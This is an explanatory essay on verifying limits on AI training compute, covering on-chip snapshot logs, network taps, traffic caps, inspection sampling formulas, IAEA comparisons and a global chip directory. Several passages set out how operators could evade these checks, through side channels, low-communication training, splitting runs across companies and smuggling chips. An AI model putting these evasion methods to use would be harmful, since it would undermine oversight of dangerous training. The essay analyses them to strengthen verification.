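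An operator could also bypass the taps by sending signals through power lines or by radio. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second, but not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, moving a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short message, such as the answer to a military question, would still get through easily. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jamming would cost less than 1% of what the monitored cluster costs.

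The auditing facility needs much stricter protection because the inspectors control equipment there that processes the operator's unencrypted data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. But the facility might fill only three server racks, which are far easier to guard than a whole data center.

Readers of the draft raised two objections that Cankaya has not fully answered. One reader argued that exact reruns would require every part of the operator's software to behave identically each time, which would slow down honest work. Cankaya replied that such consistency is already normal for inference. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. The other objection is that the AI agents that would check the records for forbidden uses will sometimes raise false alarms. If they do so often, a cheating operator can dismiss a true alarm as one more mistake.

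### Tests of network monitoring

A simpler monitor could measure only the volume of the traffic, not its content. Inspectors could use it to enforce the kind of limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed, which leaves groups of chips enough capacity for inference but not for training a large model together.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried this on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte a second between the servers and inference sent about 10 kilobytes, a 100,000-fold difference. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so inspectors would have to make an exception for it.

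They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone and exchanges updates only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At a strict limit of one megabyte a second, sending that much would take 28 hours, which a patient operator might accept for a small model. Large models are much harder to train this way. For a model with 671 billion weights, a single uncompressed exchange would be about 1.3 terabytes and take more than two weeks. Better compression or less frequent exchanges would make the limit easier to evade.

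The experiment shows that traffic volume can distinguish these kinds of work, but not that an operator would report that volume honestly. The monitoring software ran on the servers themselves, and the protocol relies on the operator to vouch for the readings. A real system would have to measure or limit the traffic with equipment the operator cannot alter.

Hardware for the more detailed taps is at an early stage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of physical taps. Amodo is also building a pilot that combines taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The device that cleans and hashes traffic exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-center connection carries 100 billion. Specialized hardware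 has cleaned traffic at that speed, but not in a system built for two sides that distrust each other.

### What the chip can still do better

Shavit designed the on-chip log for training, where network taps are weakest. A boundary tap can record every request and answer, but most of the data that chips exchange during training never leaves the building. Cankaya's approach would need taps on the fast internal links or a boundary around the whole training cluster. The draft's author therefore suggests starting with inference, and auditing finished models until inspectors have a way to verify training.

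Training that spans several data centers is harder still to monitor, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are difficult to guard. Cankaya would treat each site separately and randomly sample the traffic between them. A log on the chip would work the same way whether the other chips were in the next rack or in another country. It would also stay with a chip that the operator secretly moved to an unmonitored building, although inspectors would have to recover the chip to read it.

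Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods give the clearest view of a chip's work and could eventually have the smallest margins of error. Small margins will matter more if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, because a hidden training run could then fall within the margin of error of an outside measurement. A built-in recorder could also save a great deal of installation work, since precise outside monitoring might require making and fitting a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

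They see secure on-chip methods as a possible later step, after inspectors have begun with methods that are closer to ready. If an operator's training transcript then had to reproduce both the snapshots from the chips and the traffic from the taps, a forger would have to match two records made by different hardware.

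## How often would inspectors come, and how many chips would they check?

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, so they need rules for how often to visit and how many chips to check. The IAEA bases its rules for nuclear material on how much material a bomb requires and how quickly a state could build one. Shavit bases the rules for chips on the size of a forbidden training run and the chance of catching it.

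### The IAEA's amounts and deadlines

The IAEA calls its planning amounts significant quantities. Each is roughly one bomb's worth, including an allowance for losses in processing.

The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts. The estimate assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The agency bases each detection goal roughly on the conversion time.

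| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

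IAEA (2025) describes these goals as performance targets that determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors check a state's material. The longer the agency goes without a check, the less assurance it can give, though a missed deadline doesn't mean anyone has diverted uranium.

Even if inspectors meet the one-month goal, a well-prepared state could take high enriched uranium the day after an inspection and have the metal parts of a bomb before they return.

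Inspectors need a target chance of detection as well as a deadline. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet this goal for a single significant quantity and adopted a weaker one based on what its measurements can achieve. Kuperman and colleagues calculate that at a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, accounting alone would give a 95% chance of detection only if about 246 kilograms of plutonium were missing, enough for 30 bombs.

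Their most striking example is an accident at Sellafield in Britain, where a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Neither the operator nor the European inspectors noticed for about eight months, though the inspectors' goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within one month. Nobody had stolen the plutonium or tried to hide the leak.

For low enriched uranium, inspectors accept much less certainty. Boyer and colleagues plan for a 50% chance of detection in a state with an ordinary safeguards agreement and 20% in a state that also has an Additional Protocol. At their largest model plant, planning for 20% instead of 50% cuts the number of measurements from 1,284 to 457 a year.

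How often inspectors come and how many chips they check are partly matters of judgment. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, any safeguards system has to assume an amount of material, a period and a level of confidence. Whatever the agency chooses, a state might still divert the same amount by taking it more slowly. Shavit has to make the same three choices for AI chips, and the same objection about slow violations applies.

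### Surprise visits to the centrifuges

At an enrichment plant, the most dangerous violation is to rearrange the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can look for changed pipes, but an operator who knows the date of their visit can change the pipes back first. The IAEA therefore uses limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors demand entry to the cascade halls without warning, but only a set number of times a year. The limit protects the centrifuge design and reduces disruption to the plant.

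A surprise visit works only if it happens while the violation is under way. Suppose inspectors make 12 visits a year on random days. If the operator needs 30 days to make a bomb's worth of uranium and restore the pipes, the chance of at least one visit during that time is 64%. The chance falls to 9% if the operator needs only three days.

Boyer and colleagues similarly found in 2010 that unannounced inspections are workable against the production of high enriched uranium only if a plant takes about 20 to 30 days to make one significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants.

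Modern plants can produce weapons material far faster. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) studied a plant with eight units that could fuel about 30 large reactors. If the operator rearranged one unit and fed it low enriched uranium from the other seven, the plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month, or 17 with ten days of stored production. If the operator rearranged the whole plant and had a month's production in store, the plant could produce 13 in three days. Rearranging the pipes would take extra time, but once the plant was running, a one-month detection goal would be far too slow.

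Iran's program has raised the same concern. In 2012, outside experts estimated that Iran's largest plant would need at least two to four months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors were visiting about every two weeks. Kuperman and colleagues cite a calculation that 12 times as many centrifuges of the same type would cut the production time to two weeks.

For large plants, Boyer and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on unattended instruments. Inspectors would still make four to seven unannounced visits a year, partly to check the instruments for tampering. Goldston and colleagues add that an operator could explain a missing signal by saying that a unit was closed for maintenance. They suggest remotely monitored seals on the pipe connections an operator would need, and sensors for the hydrogen fluoride that forms when uranium gas leaks into moist air. The agency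 could use either to decide when a surprise visit was worthwhile.

### Shavit's formula

Evidence of a training run lasts longer than evidence of a rearranged pipe. A snapshot's hash stays on the chip, so inspectors can find it after the run ends. Their sample needs to include at least one chip that was used in the run and took a snapshot during it.

Shavit calculates how many chips they must examine from seven numbers:

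| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Arithmetic operations that make a run large enough for the rules | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Monitoring period in days | 30 |
| p | Chance of detection that the inspectors want | 0.9 |

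The example uses H100s and a projected language model with 280 billion weights.

One chip does a × T operations during the run, so the operator needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, which is 314 here. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is one of them is 314 ÷ 100,000, or 0.314%.

The chip must also have taken a snapshot, and about 95% of chips do so in 30 days. Multiplying the two chances gives q, the chance that one check finds evidence of the run:

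q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

In the example, q is about 0.298%, so a single check misses 99.702% of the time. The chance that n checks all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of success need this to be no more than 10%:

n = log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771

The inspectors can spread the 771 checks over the whole year. To find s, the number for each monitoring period, Shavit multiplies by the share of the run that one period covers:

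s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q) × Tₘ ÷ T

This gives about 63 chips every 30 days. Over a year, the inspectors would examine less than 1% of the operator's chips.

Shavit's table of results also gives 771 for this case. The caption sets T at 30 days, but the figures match a run of 365 days and a monitoring period of 30, so the two seem to be mixed up in the caption. For a 30-day run, the formula gives 758 checks a year.

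The chance of detection is 90% over the whole run, but only about 17% after 30 days and 68% after six months. The formula is slightly pessimistic, because a chip that has trained for two months has almost certainly taken a snapshot.

A more serious limitation is that a snapshot proves a violation only if the firmware took it after the model passed the limit H. A run that stops just past the limit will almost certainly leave no such snapshot. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit, and T covers only the second half of such a run. In the example, 314 chips would train for a year before reaching the limit, and the year of useful checks would start then.

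Inspectors could close this gap by putting half the true limit into the formula, which would raise the number of checks to about 1,543 a year. Shavit suggests that missing a run of less than twice the limit may not matter much, because models improve slowly as developers add more computation.

### Can the operator improve its chances?

Training on fewer chips for longer would barely reduce an operator's chance of being caught. Each check would be less likely to pick one of those chips, but inspectors would have time for more checks. If the operator in the example used 157 chips for two years, each check would be half as likely to succeed, but inspectors would make 1,542 checks instead of 771. The chance of detection would fall from 90% to 89.98%, and the operator would wait an extra year for the model. Shavit tried runs up to 100 times longer and found that the chance of detection never fell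 by as much as 5%.

The operator could instead use many more chips for a short time, hoping that most of them would take no snapshot. Shavit proves that this cannot lower the chance of detection. Total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too (about 11,500 in the example), but more chips would hold at least one snapshot. With 3,820 chips training for 30 days, each later check would have a 3.6% chance of finding evidence. With 38,200 chips training for three days, the chance would be 9.9%, even though only about a quarter of those chips would have taken a snapshot.

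Splitting the run between companies hides it better. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each and contribute about 31 chips apiece to the run. If inspectors made 771 checks at one company, they would have about a 21% chance of finding evidence. To get back to 90%, they would need to make 771 checks at each of the ten. Shavit considers this especially important for treaties, because a government could force its companies to cooperate. International inspectors would have to treat all the chips they monitor as one stock.

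### How many inspectors would the world need?

Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors is for the whole world's chips. It assumes that there are 10 million chips, more than five times as many as existed in 2022, and that each is three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of the 280-billion-weight model. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is more likely if operators bring them to a central place.

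There is a simpler way to see what drives the total. With Shavit's settings, and if a forbidden run needs only a small share of the chips, the formula reduces to:

checks a year ≈ 2.42 × the number of limit-sized runs that all the monitored chips could complete in a year

The 100,000 H100s in the example could complete about 318 such runs, which gives the 771 checks. The number of checks therefore depends on the world's computing capacity and on the limit. It doesn't change if faster chips replace slower ones and total capacity stays the same.

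No official count of AI chips exists for 2026, so an update has to rely on assumptions. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023. If each was about as fast as an H100, and the computing capacity sold doubled every year after that, the total by the end of 2026 would be 60 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 30 million that Shavit's assumption equals. The 60 million excludes other manufacturers' chips and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out.

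| World capacity in H100 equivalents | Checks a year, limit of 10²⁵ operations | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 229,000 | 22,900 | 2,290 |
| 60 million | 459,000 | 45,900 | 4,590 |
| 120 million | 917,000 | 91,700 | 9,170 |

If each inspector made 1,000 checks, monitoring 60 million H100 equivalents would take about 459 inspectors with a limit of 10²⁵ operations, or 46 with a limit of 10²⁶. The largest training runs are now probably well above both limits. Training on 200,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of full speed would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

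The low speed in that example also helps inspectors. Shavit cautiously assumes that a cheating operator runs each chip at its maximum speed. If the operator managed only 40% of that speed, it would need 785 chips instead of 314, and inspectors could catch it with about 308 checks a year instead of 771.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build a model with a given ability using less computation. If a dangerous ability that once took 10²⁶ operations came to need only 10²⁵, the limit would have to fall too, and inspectors would need ten times as many checks. Shavit expects the system to keep working for training runs near the frontier, but not necessarily for models that used to be at the frontier.

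The least certain number may be the 1,000 chips each inspector would check a year, or about four every working day. IAEA staff verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA, or about 100 for each of its 280 inspectors. The comparison is rough because inspectors have many other duties. The agency carried out 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Nobody has timed a chip inspection that includes a search for skilled tampering. If an inspector could check only 100 chips a year, the limit of 10²⁶ would require about 460 inspectors and the limit of 10²⁵ about 4,600.

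Baker roughly estimates that the burden of inspections, including both money and interruptions to data centers, would be no more than about what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. For this estimate, Baker assumes that cheaters could not switch to ordinary consumer chips.

Inspectors' pay would be a small part of the cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a range for international inspectors that tops out at $130,000 a year. At that rate, 460 inspectors would cost about $60 million a year, the price of 2,000 H100s.

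The interruptions also look manageable. An AI server typically holds eight chips, so an operator with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers. If each of the 771 checks removed a different server from use for a week, the operator would lose about 0.12% of a year's capacity. The loss would be larger if removing a server stopped a training run on thousands of others, so operators would need spare servers ready to take over.

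These estimates leave out the trusted clusters that test the training transcripts and the work of developing secure chips.

### A list of every chip

If an operator trains on chips that are not on the inspectors' list, the inspectors have no chance of detecting it, no matter how many listed chips they check.

The list has to be nearly complete, because a forbidden run needs only a small share of the world's chips. If the list covered 99.9% of 4 million H100s, the missing 0.1% would be 4,000 chips, about enough to train Shavit's trillion-weight model in a year.

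Shavit proposes a directory of chips that begins at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the type that AI training uses. Inspectors could count the plants' output, perhaps with cameras on the key machines. Any country that built a new plant would need specialized equipment from abroad, which would help others find the plant.

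The next stage is harder to watch because it involves more companies. Factories make many chips on one wafer, and other companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips. Each shipment between these companies would need secure transport and a record of who held it. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its owner, the directory would link the owner to the chip's identity number, and the owner would have to report any later sale or loss.

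The supply chain crosses many borders, so no single inspector could run this system. Shavit would give the job to a group of governments and exempt individuals who own data-center chips, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total.

Random checks of the chips' logs would help keep the directory accurate, because inspectors ask to see particular chips. Suppose an operator with 100,000 registered chips secretly sells 4,000 of them. If inspectors ask for 63 chips each month, they have a 92% chance of asking for at least one of the sold chips in the first month. If the operator sold only 314, the chance would be 18% in the first month and 91% within a year.

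Today's export controls have no such directory, and chips have gone missing. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the US Senate Banking Committee about chips reaching China in breach of American rules. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling.

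Huang blamed the smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's chips go into computers that other companies sell on, and Huang said the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer". A directory that recorded only the first buyer would not show where these chips ended up.

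Nvidia had also tried to check what happened to chips it supplied to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang said that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center sets them up, and that Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

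Nvidia could only refuse further sales, which did nothing about the boxes it had not seen. Under Shavit's system, the buyer would have agreed to inspections in advance, and failing to produce a chip would count against it. But inspectors would have to open boxes as well as read logs, because a chip in storage has no snapshots and a box might be empty.

A chip's user may also be different from its owner. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A directory would correctly list a Singaporean owner. The log on the chip would still record the training, but the owner would need its customer's transcript to explain the snapshots. Cloud companies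 would therefore have to require customers to keep transcripts and provide them when inspectors ask.

### Is 30 days soon enough?

Shavit aims to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, but does not base that deadline on how soon a finished model could do harm. The IAEA's deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. A finished AI model needs no comparable conversion. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and a data-center connection that carries 100 billion bits a second can copy them in under three minutes. The operator could then hide copies in several countries before anyone examined a chip.

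Daley objects to detection after training because inspectors who find a finished model have no reliable way to get every copy back.

Shavit's partial answer was to use a lower limit and check chips on a rolling basis. If inspectors put a quarter of the true limit into the formula, they would have a 90% chance of finding the run by the time it reached half the true limit. For the operator with 100,000 chips, this would take about 3,090 checks a year, or 254 every 30 days. If the operator was using 314 chips and needed a year to reach the true limit, inspectors who found the run at the halfway point would have about six months to intervene.

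However, a run at half the limit hasn't broken the rule yet, and the operator could say that it planned to stop before reaching the limit. Inspectors would have a clearer case if operators had to declare in advance every run above a quarter of the limit, because failing to declare one would itself be a violation.

Rolling checks are much less useful against an operator that trains quickly. If the operator in the example used all 100,000 of its H100s, it could do the same training in about 28 hours at full speed, or three days at 40%. Even at the higher rate of 254 checks every 30 days, inspectors would examine only about 25 chips in those three days. They might find a snapshot, but to learn what the run was, they would still need to get the transcript and rerun parts of it. Large data centers can therefore outpace monthly inspections, much as large centrifuge plants can.

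A higher limit gives inspectors more time. Training the trillion-weight model would take about 37 days on the same 100,000 chips at 40% of full speed. But an operator with more or faster chips would finish sooner, so a fixed 30-day period would soon become too long. For the fastest runs, inspectors would need to know about the training before it started, or get a warning from a chip or an outside instrument during it.

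The prospect of detection could still deter a run, even if detection came late. A 90% chance of exposure would be too great a risk for an operator that needs to appear compliant. An operator that did one such run a year for three years would have only a 0.1% chance of escaping detection every time. If caught, it could also lose its chips, and with them the ability to train a successor. But this threat would do little to deter a government that expected a single model to give it a decisive advantage.
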